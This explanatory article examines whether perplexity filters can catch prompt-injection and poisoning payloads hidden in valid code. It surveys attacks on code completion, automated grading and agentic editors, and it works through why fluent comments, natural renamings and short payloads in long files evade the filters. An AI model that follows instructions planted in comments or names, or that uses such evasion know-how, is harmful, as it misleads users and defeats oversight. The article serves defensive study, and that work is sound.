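# Can perplexity filters detect adversarial payloads hidden in valid code?

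## What are perplexity filters and syntactically valid payloads?

Programmers, teachers and companies now give source code to language models to complete, review, grade or edit. The model reads the whole file, including comments and names that have no effect when the program runs, so an attacker who can edit them can change what the model does. The text the attacker adds or changes is the payload. A perplexity filter measures how improbable an input is according to a language model and blocks the input if the score exceeds a limit. It is among the defences that require the least computation. Researchers proposed it in 2023 to protect chatbots from attack strings that read as gibberish. Some payloads in code, however, are grammatical comments or plausible variable names in a file that still compiles and passes its tests.

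### Perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To score an existing text, a defender runs it through the model and records the probability the model gave each token. The token's negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A token with a probability near 1 has an NLL near 0, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand has an NLL of about 6.9.

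Perplexity is the exponential of the mean NLL. For a text x of t tokens, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, give the formula as

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ), with the sum running from i = 1 to t.

Suppose the line `return total / count` splits into four tokens and a model gives them the (invented) probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. The four NLLs are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 0.22. Their mean is 1.15, and the exponential of 1.15 gives a perplexity of about 3.2. This is roughly equivalent to choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step. If an odd name with a probability of 0.0008 replaces `count`, the last NLL becomes 7.13, the mean rises to 2.88, and the perplexity of the line rises to 17.8.

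These values depend on the scoring model. A model trained mainly on code and one trained mainly on web pages will give the same line different perplexities, so a threshold that suits one can't be assumed to suit the other.

High perplexity does not indicate harm either. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example using GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, and "This film is bad" has a perplexity of 237. Adding a second "d" to "good" raises the first sentence's perplexity to 1,045 without changing its meaning.

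### The two generic filters

The simpler filter applies one threshold to the whole input. The defender chooses a scoring model, computes the perplexity of a sample of acceptable inputs and uses the results to set the threshold. The filter then computes the perplexity of each new input and blocks any input above the threshold. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. They wanted to catch attack strings attached to requests, so the requests on their own had to pass.

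The windowed filter averages the same token scores over short stretches of text and blocks the input if any stretch's average exceeds the limit. Jain and colleagues cut the text into contiguous chunks of ten tokens. Other versions slide the window along the text so that the stretches overlap. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a sliding window of ten tokens to detect manipulated answers in contests judged by a language model, and sets the limit so that the filter flags at most 5 percent of harmless answers.

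Neither filter parses code, so tokens in a comment count the same as tokens in a statement, and a window may start halfway through a string and end in the next assignment.

Both also need token probabilities, which the operator of a commercial model may not supply. Jain and colleagues could get them from the protected models, because these were open models of about seven billion parameters. Otherwise the defender runs a surrogate model locally, as Alon and Kamfonas did with GPT-2. For *CodeSentinel*, a detector built for code, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried surrogates ranging from 350 million to about four billion parameters.

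Both 2023 papers responded to Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that Andy Zou and colleagues had published earlier that year. The algorithm searches for a string of tokens that, when added to the end of a harmful request, makes a chatbot comply. It selects strings only for their effect on the chatbot, so they come out as an unreadable jumble of word fragments and punctuation. Nearly 90 percent of the strings Alon and Kamfonas generated had a GPT-2 perplexity above 1,000.

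In the same paper, Alon and Kamfonas also scored 79 handwritten jailbreaks and found perplexities in the range of normal text. Their best detector, which combined perplexity with prompt length, caught none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks in its test set. They also found that harmless material, including programming code, could score high. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the same warning for code, web addresses and mathematics. Attack strings have also become more readable since 2023. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) reports that fluent attack strings can match the whole-prompt perplexity of ordinary prompts, though perplexity measured over smaller windows of the prompt may still spike.

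### Indirect prompt injection in four code tasks

In the chatbot attacks, the attacker is the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the name indirect prompt injection to attacks in which the attacker plants text in material that a model will read during someone else's task. When the victim asks an ordinary question, the application fetches the planted text along with the other material. They listed code completion as a target because a completion model may read code that a developer has imported from a public repository.

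In code completion, the model receives the code around the cursor, often with related files, and suggests what comes next. The attacker wants it to suggest insecure code. In security review, the model classifies code as vulnerable or safe, and the attacker wants it to classify a vulnerable program as safe.

When a model grades code, the student being graded can plant instructions in it. In *The Compliance Paradox* (January 2026), Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues inserted instructions into student programs in C, C++, Java and Python and had nine models mark the programs out of 100. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, which in this study meant raising the mark by more than 15 points over that of the clean program. Payloads that gave the grader a lenient persona had an average success rate of 95.8 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 29.5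 percent with GPT-5 Mini.

An attack can do the most harm in agentic editing, because the editor can run commands on the developer's machine. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote 314 payloads for two such editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, running on Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attack success rates ranged from 41 to 84 percent. The payloads were in coding-rule files, plain-language instructions that developers import to guide the editor, and the researchers had switched on automatic execution of commands. The figures therefore show how much an agent may do for an attacker, but they don't measure how often a payload inside source code would succeed.

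### Four places in a valid program

The following Python function is harmless. It averages some sensor readings and returns the result with a label.

```python
def average(readings):
    # Readings come from the north sensor.
    label = "north sensor"
    total = sum(readings)
    if False:
        total = total + 1
    return label, total / len(readings)
```

It contains all four of the places where Cheng and colleagues look for payloads.

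| Place | In this function | What Python's parser keeps | What a model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | the line starting with `#` | nothing | the whole sentence |
| String | `"north sensor"` | the exact text, as a constant | the same text, as words |
| Identifier | `average`, `readings`, `label`, `total` | the spelling, as a name for a value or function | the everyday meaning of the words in the name |
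| Dead code | the two lines from `if False:` | both statements | two more statements, with nothing to set them apart except the condition |

Python's syntax ignores comments, according to the *Lexical analysis* chapter of the Python documentation, except that a comment in the first two lines of a file can declare the character encoding Python uses to read it. Python sets no upper limit on the length of names, so an identifier can hold a whole phrase joined by underscores. The documentation's *ast* page shows that the tree built by the parser keeps names and strings as nodes with their text intact.

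A Python docstring is a string at the top of a function that describes it. The compiler stores it with the function, where other code can read it, so editing a docstring changes the output of a program that prints its docstrings as help text. Sahoo and colleagues incorrectly group docstrings with comments, as text that the compiler discards.

Python's own syntax tree leaves out comments, so it would be a poor tool for finding payloads. CodeSentinel uses the Tree-sitter parser, whose syntax tree keeps comments as nodes, so the detector can examine each comment, string and name separately. Cheng and colleagues define the fourth hiding place more broadly than dead code. Their "decoy" is any valid statement or block that stands out to the model but is only weakly connected to the program's main logic, and some decoys may run.

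Not all payloads in these places contain instructions. Cheng and colleagues also tested their detector on statistically odd fragments that an algorithm had tuned, and on natural-looking name changes that bias a model's answer without telling it to do anything.

Two properties of a payload are easy to run together. A file is syntactically valid if the parser accepts it. A change is semantics-preserving if the running program behaves as it did before. Sahoo and colleagues state them as separate requirements on the attacker: the altered program must compile, and for every input it must give the same output as the original. The function above shows how the two come apart:

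- If `total` gets a new name everywhere, the file is valid and the behaviour is unchanged.
- If `total` gets a new name only in the last line, the file still parses, but Python stops with an error on reaching that line.
- If the string changes, the file parses and runs but returns a different label.
- If the comment loses its `#`, the parser rejects the file.

A parser checks whether a file is syntactically valid by comparing it against a grammar, without using a language model. The parser either accepts or rejects the file, whereas perplexity comes in degrees and varies with the model used to score it. Sahoo and colleagues claim that perplexity filters are insufficient against their syntactically valid payloads, but they did not test a filter.

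### Injected text and poisoned training data

Much of the research on hostile text in code concerns a different attack, the poisoning of training data. The attacker adds altered programs to the data a model will learn from. Each program contains a trigger, such as a particular line of dead code, together with the behaviour the attacker wants. After training, the model shows that behaviour when the trigger appears in its input. An injected payload doesn't require tampering with the training data, because it acts at inference time, when the trained model reads the file. Greshake and colleagues point out that their injection attack takes less skill and money than planting these "backdoors", and almost no control over the model.

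The defender's constraints also differ between training and inference. Someone cleaning a training set can take hours, look for a trigger that recurs across many programs, and lose little by deleting a few good ones. A filter at inference time may have only a single file to examine and must answer while a developer waits, and each false positive withholds code that somebody needs. Three detectors that Cheng and colleagues use for comparison come from work on poisoning. DePA computes perplexity line by line, KillBadCode deletes tokens and measures how natural the remaining code looks, and CodeGarrison trains a classifier on learned representations of code. A good result on a poisoned data set is evidence that a score can pick out odd lines in valid code, but weaker evidence that the same score would stop an injected comment that occurs once.

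### Measuring a detector

A detector's true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of bad items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Jain and colleagues measured average false positive rates of 6.3 percent for the whole-input filter and 8.9 percent for the windowed filter on ordinary instructions to a chatbot. They considered these rates too high for a filter that rejects everything it flags.

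Precision is the share of flagged items that really are bad. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low whenever either of them is low. Suppose 50 of 1,000 files contain a payload, and a detector flags 40 of the bad files and 40 of the harmless ones. Recall is 0.80, the false positive rate is 4.2 percent, precision is 0.50 and F1 is 0.62. If only 10 of the 1,000 files are bad and recall and the false positive rate stay the same, the detector flags 8 bad files and about 42 harmless ones, so precision drops to 0.16 and F1 to 0.27. An F1 score from a test set that is half payloads therefore overstates how well the detector would perform on a repository where payloads are rare.

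AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random bad item above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) used Llama-2-7B to compute the perplexity of planted prose documents. The AUROC was 0.548 on general-knowledge questions, barely above chance. It was 0.197 on financial questions, because the planted documents were more fluent than the real ones, with a mean perplexity of 11.4 against 20.1. On those questions, a filter that blocks high perplexity would have tended to block real documents instead of planted ones.

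The scores also depend on the unit being counted. Cheng and colleagues compute F1 over the nodes of the syntax tree but attack success over whole code samples. A file with one planted comment can therefore add one bad node and dozens of harmless ones to the F1 calculation. A detector with a modest F1 by node can still stop most attacks, or it can miss the one node that contains the attack.

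## Does valid syntax make a payload look normal to a language model?

Sahoo and colleagues write in *The Compliance Paradox* that "standard defenses (e.g., perplexity filters) are insufficient" against their payloads because the payloads are syntactically valid. If that reason were correct, any payload that a parser accepts would get past a perplexity filter, however odd its wording.

### The study behind the claim

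The attack exploits text in a file that a compiler discards but a language model processes. Sahoo and colleagues insert their payloads in three ways: as text in comments and docstrings, as new names for variables and functions, and as strings in a branch that never runs.

They count 17 types of attack, although their appendix describes 19. Many give the grader a new role or try to persuade it with appeals to fairness, authority or friendship. Others dictate the form of the answer. A few disguise the request with emoji, a cipher or a language that is rare in training data, such as Swahili.

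The full collection has about 25,000 student programs, averaging 45 to 50 lines each. Grading all of them under every attack with nine models would have cost too much, so the researchers used stratified samples of 650 programs for the largest models and 2,500 for the lighter ones. The table shows how often a payload raised the mark by more than 15 points, averaged over C, C++, Java and Python. The last column is the role-play rate minus the paper's reported gap between role play and the average of all attacks.

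| Model | Role play (%) | Average of all attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.8 | 36.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92.2 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.0 | 24.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.7 | 38.8 |
| GPT-5 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.4 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 29.5 | 25.4 |

The rates above 90 percent are therefore for the strongest attack, and a typical attack had a much lower rate. GPT-5's two figures are identical, which suggests that the researchers ran only the role play attack on it.

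GPT-5 was also far easier to mislead in C++ (91.0 percent) than in Python (62.1 percent). Sahoo and colleagues think the long block comments and headers of C++ mask the payload. But Java has the same comment syntax, and GPT-5's rate in Java was the lowest of the four languages, at 60.1 percent.

Other studies confirm that the attack works. Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025), in *How to Trick Your AI TA*, tested six models and also found role play the most effective, with an average success rate of about 88 percent, ranging from 58.2 percent on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 97.5 percent on GPT-4.1 Mini. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, applied the attack to written answers in subjects such as chemistry and essay writing. They found that graders built on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, remained highly vulnerable.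 As defences, they tried protective instructions and guard models, which are separate models that screen the input or output.

### An argument without a test

Sahoo and colleagues did not test their claim about perplexity filters, and they list among their limitations that they evaluated no defence. They used only text that a person can read and left out fragments tuned by an algorithm, the kind of attack that perplexity filters were first proposed to catch.

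The researchers acknowledge that a strict compilation check might reject some of their injections, particularly in C++. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.1-8B often gave full marks to programs that did not compile, so the attack can succeed even when the file isn't valid code.

A larger gap is that their formal conditions on the attacker don't limit how improbable the payload may be. They require only that the code stay valid and behave the same, and that the changes stay in places that don't affect execution.

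### Validity and probability

In some parts of a program, whether the code parses is closely linked to its perplexity under a language model. After the opening of a Python `for` loop, the grammar permits very few next tokens, and a model trained on code will have learned to predict them. An English sentence in the middle of that loop would break the syntax and probably raise the perplexity too. An attacker can avoid both problems by putting the sentence in a comment.

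Inside the comment, however, the grammar imposes almost no limits. Suppose an attacker fills a comment with n tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of V tokens, leaving out any that would end the line. There are Vⁿ possible comments, and the parser accepts all of them. The probabilities that a model assigns to them cannot add up to more than 1, so their average probability is at most 1/Vⁿ. By Jensen's inequality, the mean NLL per token, averaged over all these comments, is at least ln V. For CodeGemma, one of the code models that Yang, Yao and colleagues (2024) attacked in *TPIA*, V is about 256,000, so the average NLL would be at least about 12.5, equivalent to a perplexity of 256,000. A grammatical English comment in the same place, which the parser would also accept, might have a perplexity in the tens or hundreds.

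Some real payloads, though not random, are closer to random text than to English. Yang and colleagues used an algorithm to choose fragments of about 12 tokens, which they placed in comments to make a completion model suggest insecure code. The average attack success rates were 82.0 percent on CodeGemma-2B, 86.6 percent on CodeGemma-7B and 84.9 percent on CodeGeeX2-6B. The researchers acknowledge that the fragments lack fluency, so these payloads should be improbable to a language model even though they are valid code. The study doesn't confirm this, because Yang and colleagues didn't try a perplexity filter either. They compared the model's internal representations of clean and altered code, and found the two almost indistinguishable.

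*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) measured perplexity on 72 pairs of short, harmless Java programs. Both programs in a pair were valid and did the same thing, but one contained a construction known to confuse programmers, such as an assignment that the next line overwrites. The confusing versions had significantly higher perplexity under Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The difference was clearest in the few tokens of the construction itself. In one pair, the average perplexity of those tokens rose from 1 to 9, while that of the whole program rose only from 20 to 26. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015), a study of ten Java projects, found that code with bugs was less predictable than the same code after the fix.

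Perplexity also varies widely among ordinary files. In *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025) scored 2,254 files in 14 programming languages with 18 models. Shell scripts had the highest median perplexity in every model, and Java was always among the three lowest. A filter with one threshold for a mixed repository would therefore tend to flag harmless Shell scripts before it flagged Java files. A language's share of the training data did not reliably predict its perplexity in LLaMA, the only model for which the researchers could check this. They suggest that strict typing makes code easier to predict because it leaves fewer legal continuations. If so, grammar influences perplexity, though it doesn't determine the score of a particular comment.

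Kotti and colleagues also scored the files with and without their comments. Comments raised a file's perplexity in all 18 models, but the median increase never exceeded 0.96 percent. The models thus treat English prose as a normal part of source code, which helps an attacker who writes a plain English comment.

Fluent prose can also pass a perplexity filter. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran one on jailbreaks written as ordinary requests, and it flagged none of 3,000 records. Valid code syntax can't explain this result, because the prompts are prose. The result is less impressive than it looks, since the records come from only 100 prompts. The researchers also define the jailbreaks they study as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range, so a filter could hardly have caught them. But the prompts came from more than 40 public sources, which shows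 that such attacks already circulate.

### What to expect from each kind of payload

If perplexity depends on probability rather than validity, equally valid payloads should get very different scores. The table gives the predicted perplexity of five kinds of payload. Each prediction is for the payload alone, because a few odd tokens may barely change the average for a long file.

| Payload | Predicted perplexity | Reason |
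|---|---|---|
| Fluent instruction in a comment, docstring or string | Near that of ordinary comments, perhaps with a rise at the first words | The sentence is grammatical, and only the change of subject is unexpected |
| Optimised fragment in a comment or string | High | An algorithm picked the tokens for their effect on the target model, without regard to readability |
| Natural renaming of variables or functions | Near that of the original code | A programmer could have chosen the new name |
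| Cipher or emoji in identifiers | High at first, then lower | The characters are rare in names, but a model can predict a name better once it has appeared |
| Dead code | Low to moderate | Common statements are predictable, unless they have no connection with the lines around them |

The perplexity of a fluent instruction depends on context as well as grammar. In a function that averages sensor readings, a comment about calibrating the sensor and one about medieval farming may be equally well written, but the second will have higher perplexity. Perplexity also depends on the scoring model. A correct Swahili sentence may have high perplexity under a model trained on little Swahili, so the multilingual payloads of Sahoo and colleagues could be easier to flag than their English ones.

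The evidence suggests that whether renamed code looks normal to a language model depends on how natural the new names are. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) compared real code with versions changed in several ways that preserved its behaviour. Renaming identifiers was the only change that raised cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, above the level of the real code. But an attacker can choose names more carefully. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022), human judges found renamings natural when the algorithm was limited to plausible substitutes, and unnatural when it was not. Human judgement is only a stand-in for perplexity here. Renaming attacks may also contain no instruction for a filter to find, which raises further problems.

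Ciphers should be easier to notice. *Broken-Token* (2025) reports that encoded text splits into more and shorter tokens than the same text unencoded, because the tokenizer has few long tokens that match it. Valid syntax also limits where some of these payloads can go. Python allows letters from many scripts in a name but not emoji, so an emoji payload has to go in a comment or a string.

The dead code row is the least certain. In the 2023 comparison, only renaming raised cross-entropy, but the model used there predicts each token from just the one before it, so it cannot detect that a whole statement is out of place. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025), the paper that introduced KillBadCode, reports that poisoned code is measurably less natural than clean code. Attackers who poison training data often use dead code as the trigger, so this result suggests that dead code raises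 perplexity, at least when the trigger fits badly with the program around it.

A fluent instruction should pass a perplexity filter, but a person who opens the file can read it. Yang and colleagues kept their fragments short partly because they considered long readable comments too conspicuous, and they accepted that the text would look odd to a model. In the grading studies, the odder payloads were also weaker. Sahoo and colleagues found that renaming attacks were less effective against larger models, and in their 2025 study the emoji attack lowered the marks given by the small Gemma 3 model. A filter that caught only the odd payloads would miss role play, the attack that misled graders most often.

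Sahoo and colleagues are therefore probably right that a perplexity filter would miss most of their payloads. Judging by the descriptions in their appendix, about 14 of the 19 attack types consist of readable English, which is common in comments. Such a payload is hard for the filter to detect because its words are probable and suit the file around them. Valid syntax keeps the payload from causing a parsing error, but a comment full of gibberish is also valid, and a filter may well catch it.

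## Why does a threshold on perplexity miss short payloads in long files?

A filter is less likely to catch an improbable comment when it averages the comment with more code. A whole-file filter weights every token equally, so hundreds of ordinary tokens can outweigh a few very unusual ones. Cheng and colleagues call this dilution and list it among the weaknesses of existing defences.

### Dilution in a worked example

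The numbers in this example are invented. A harmless file has 1,000 tokens with a mean NLL of 1.0, which is a perplexity of 2.72. Other harmless files vary around that mean in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. An attacker adds a 30-token comment with a mean NLL of 4.0, or a perplexity of 55 on its own. The file's new mean is

(1,000 × 1.0 + 30 × 4.0) / 1,030 = 1.087

and its perplexity rises from 2.72 to 2.97.

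To limit false positives to 1 percent of harmless files, a defender has to set the threshold at an NLL of 1.70, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The average poisoned file scores far below that. Only about 2 percent of poisoned files exceed the threshold, and those would have scored high even without the payload.

A payload of m tokens with mean NLL b, added to a file of n tokens with mean NLL a, raises the file's mean by m(b − a)/(n + m). The comment in the example would need to be about 300 tokens long to bring the average file up to the threshold. Even a comment of 30 random tokens from CodeGemma's vocabulary, at the mean NLL of 12.5 calculated earlier, would raise the file's mean only to 1.33, and the filter would catch only about 11 percent of such files.

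Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, tested whole-file perplexity on real Python code. They were studying poisoned training data, so their files contained triggers and insecure code instead of instructions to a model. They also put random tokens at a few positions in each poisoned file, which should have raised its perplexity. Yet when they scored the files with a clean 350-million-parameter CodeGen model, the 2 percent with the highest perplexity included at most 3.18 percent of the poisoned files. Removing 80 percent of the poisoned files would have required discarding at least 48 percent of all the data. Rubel and colleagues attribute this to the length of the files, which ran to hundreds or thousands of tokens. The percentages are rough, because for each vulnerability the poisoned files were variants of only 40 originals.

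### Why harmless code varies so much

The filter would do better if harmless files had more similar scores. But even with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the filter in the example would catch only about 7 percent of the poisoned files. Real code is unlikely to be that uniform, because it mixes highly predictable text with highly unpredictable text.

In *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012), Hindle, Barr and colleagues argued that programmers repeat themselves enough for a statistical language model to predict what they write. They measured this with n-gram models, which predict each token from the few before it. English had a cross-entropy of just under 8 bits per token, or a perplexity a little below 256. Java fell below 2 bits in some cases, a perplexity under 4.

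Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018) later confirmed the gap in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, finding Java about 3 to 5.4 bits per token more predictable than English, depending on the type of model. C, Clojure, Haskell and Ruby were also more predictable. Strict grammar was only part of the reason. When the researchers removed keywords, operators and punctuation, the remaining sequences of names and values were still more repetitive in code than in English.

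These averages leave out much of the text where a payload can hide. Both studies removed comments before measuring, and Casalnuovo and colleagues also counted the whole content of a string as one token. A filter that processes the complete file has to handle comments and the full content of strings.

Names add to the variation. *Combining Code Embedding with Static Analysis for Function-Call Completion* (2020) cites earlier findings that variable and function names account for most of the unpredictability in code. Casalnuovo and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by giving their n-gram model a cache, which raises the probability of recently used tokens. The cache lowered entropy by 1.2 to 2.0 bits per token in the five programming languages but not in English. A short file that introduces many names therefore tends to have higher perplexity than a long one that keeps reusing them.

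Some harmless content is unpredictable by design. A SHA-256 hash, which programmers use to check that a download is intact, is a string of 64 hexadecimal digits that behaves like 256 random bits. No model can predict it, so its total NLL will average at least 256 × ln 2, or about 177, compared with 120 for the planted comment in the example. Even if the tokenizer splits the hash into 64 single digits, adding it to the 1,000-token file raises the mean to 1.106, more than the payload does. Encryption keys and images encoded as text have the same effect, and a file may contain hundreds of lines of them. Web addresses, by contrast, are partly predictable. Comments in languages that the scorer has rarely seen also tend to score high.

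The result is a skewed distribution. On Rubel and colleagues' clean test data, the 350-million-parameter model had a mean perplexity of 3.52 but a median of 2.37. A model with about six billion parameters lowered both figures, to 2.77 and 1.70, but the mean was still well above the median. A gap that large suggests that a minority of samples have very high perplexity. The normal curve in the worked example has no such tail, so the example probably overstates how well the filter works. With real files, the defender would have to set the threshold further above the perplexity of a typical file to keep false positives at 1 percent.

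### A scorer trained on other text

The choice of scoring model can widen the spread further. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) ran several models on the same files and adjusted for their different tokenizers. The table gives perplexities for three of the models.

| Scoring model | Python | C | PHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot (learned only from Python) | 2.95 | 19.23 | 19.91 |
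| PolyCoder 2.7B (learned from 12 programming languages) | 3.18 | 2.33 | 3.70 |
| GPT-J 6B (learned from English text and code) | 2.68 | 2.82 | 2.81 |

If a defender used CodeParrot to set a threshold on Python files and then applied it to a mixed repository, the filter would block most of the C and PHP. GPT-J is a general model, but it did about as well as PolyCoder because its training data included code.

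A model trained only on prose would probably treat all code roughly as CodeParrot treats C. It would assign low probability to brackets, indentation and compound names, so even harmless files would have high perplexity. An English comment would still score normally. Suppose the model gives code a mean NLL of 3.5 and a planted comment a mean of 3.0. Adding the comment would then lower the file's perplexity, and a longer comment would lower it more, so the filter would be less likely to block the file with the payload than without it. This is a risk with GPT-2, the scorer that Alon and Kamfonas used, because OpenAI trained it on web pages.

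Training the scorer on the defender's own code causes a different problem. Hindle and colleagues trained a model on each of ten Java projects and tested it on the other nine. Code from other projects was always harder to predict than unseen code from the same project. Imported code will therefore tend to score high because somebody else wrote it. Payloads often arrive in imported code, but harmless libraries will tend to score high too.

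The false positive rate can vary a lot between scorers, even when the defender resets the threshold for each one. In tests by Jain and colleagues, the windowed filter flagged 2.5 percent of harmless instructions with ChatGLM-6B and 16.2 percent with Guanaco-7B. Kotti and colleagues measured each programming language's median perplexity under different models, and the median correlation between pairs of models was 0.95, so the same languages will probably cause most of the false alarms whichever scorer the defender picks.

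### What windows gain and cost

A windowed filter avoids most of the dilution. In the worked example, a 30-token window that lines up with the payload has a mean NLL of 4.0, while the whole file has a mean of 1.087. However, the filter now tests each file many times, and one false alarm is enough to block the file.

A file of 1,000 tokens contains 33 separate windows of 30 tokens. If 1 percent of harmless windows exceed the threshold and the windows are independent, the chance that a harmless file of this length has at least one window above the threshold is 1 − 0.99³³, or about 28 percent. For a file of 10,000 tokens, the chance is 96 percent.

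Windows in real code aren't independent. A table of hashes can push ten neighbouring windows over the threshold at once, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer files. The false-alarm rate for the 1,000-token file could be between 1 and 33 percent, depending on how strongly the windows are related.

To bring false alarms back down to 1 percent of files, again assuming independence, the defender has to raise the threshold until only 0.03 percent of harmless windows exceed it. Suppose window scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, wider than for whole files because short averages are noisier. The threshold then rises from 2.86 to 3.74. The payload with a mean NLL of 4.0 still exceeds it, but a more fluent comment with a mean of 3.0, a perplexity of about 20, no longer does.

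Alignment also matters when the windows don't overlap. If the payload is split evenly between two windows, each contains 15 payload tokens and 15 ordinary ones, and both average 2.5, below even the lower threshold. Sliding the window one token at a time solves this, but the added windows can only increase false positives at a given threshold. Scoring whole lines or syntax nodes is another way to keep a payload in one piece.

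No window length suits every payload. A 100-token window around the 30-token comment has an average NLL of only 1.9 because the surrounding code dilutes the comment. In a five-token window, a single rare name with an NLL of 12 raises the average to 3.2, so harmless names will constantly set off the filter. In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested windows of 2 to 20 tokens against attack strings tuned on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B to keep perplexity low. A ten-token window worked best on average, but it still missed 17 percent of the 20-token strings, 32 percent of the 10-token strings and 27 percent of the 5-token strings.

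A filter may also leave some tokens unscored. A model needs preceding text to make good predictions, so Kotti and colleagues used the first 512 tokens of each long file only as context. In files shorter than 2,048 tokens, they left the first half unscored. That is reasonable for comparing languages, but a filter built the same way would not score a payload in the opening comment.

### Most alarms are false when payloads are rare

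Suppose a better filter has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate, and one file in 10,000 is poisoned. In a million files, the filter catches 90 of the 100 poisoned files. It also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms are real.

The whole-file filter in the worked example has the same false positive rate but catches only 2 of the 100 payloads, so about one alarm in 5,000 is real. A windowed filter that flags 28 percent of harmless files would raise about 280,000 false alarms.

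For half of the alarms to be real at 90 percent recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent, or one harmless file in 11,000. To measure a rate that low, a defender would need to score tens of thousands of files known to be clean. Jain and colleagues suggest passing flagged inputs to other defences instead of rejecting them. In the 90 percent case, the second check would then cover about 10,000 files instead of a million, but the filter would miss ten payloads.

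### A limit on every detector

How much better could another detector do? The answer depends on how different poisoned inputs are from harmless ones. Let H be the probability distribution of harmless inputs and P that of poisoned inputs. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. In the notation of *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), adapted to this case, it is

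TV(P, H) = max |P(E) − H(E)|, with the maximum taken over all events E.

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same input. For any detector,

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P, H).

A deterministic detector flags a fixed set A of inputs, so its true positive rate is P(A) and its false positive rate is H(A). TV(P, H) is the maximum of P(A) − H(A) over all such sets, so no deterministic detector can exceed it. A randomized detector is a mixture of deterministic ones, so the difference between its rates is an average of theirs and cannot exceed TV(P, H) either.

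The limit applies to a perplexity threshold, a trained classifier and a person reading the file. A detector can have 90 percent recall and 1 percent false positives only if the total variation (TV) distance is at least 0.89. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derives a related bound for any two distributions, AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. At a distance of 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68.

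Perplexity may fall far short of this limit. Suppose every attacker pasted in the same comment, and no honest programmer had ever written it. The distance would be 1, and a plain text search would find every payload with no false positives. If the comment had the same length and NLL as the one in the worked example, whole-file perplexity would have an AUROC of about 0.58, and its true positive rate would exceed its false positive rate by at most 12 percentage points at any threshold.

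*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that a likelihood-ratio detector reaches the limit. This detector divides the probability of an input under P by its probability under H. Perplexity uses only an estimate of the probability under H. For example, two 20-token comments might each have a probability of 10⁻³⁰ in harmless code, which gives both a perplexity of about 32. If attackers write the first with probability 10⁻²⁰ and the second with probability 10⁻³⁵, the first is far more suspicious, but a perplexity filter cannot tell them apart.

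In practice, a defender doesn't know P, and an attacker can change it after learning how the detector works. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* notes that estimating the distance between real text distributions from samples is extremely difficult, so we can't put a number on the limit for code. If attackers can steer a model with comments or names that honest programmers also write, the distance may be small, in which case no detector that looks only at the file will do well. Several files from the same attacker are easier to detect than one, because the distance approaches 1 as independent samples accumulate.

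Perplexity can miss a difference that another method finds, as it did in Rubel and colleagues' files. They also tried spectral signatures, a method that looks for unusual internal activations in the model trained on the poisoned data. For all but one type of attack, this method removed 80 percent of the poisoned files by discarding about 3 percent of the data, while perplexity had to discard at least 48 percent. But the method was mostly detecting near-duplicates. In a version of the data with almost none, it had to discard 86 percent to remove the same share of poisoned files. A filter that sees one file at a time would have no duplicates to compare.

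## What happened when perplexity detectors were tried on code?

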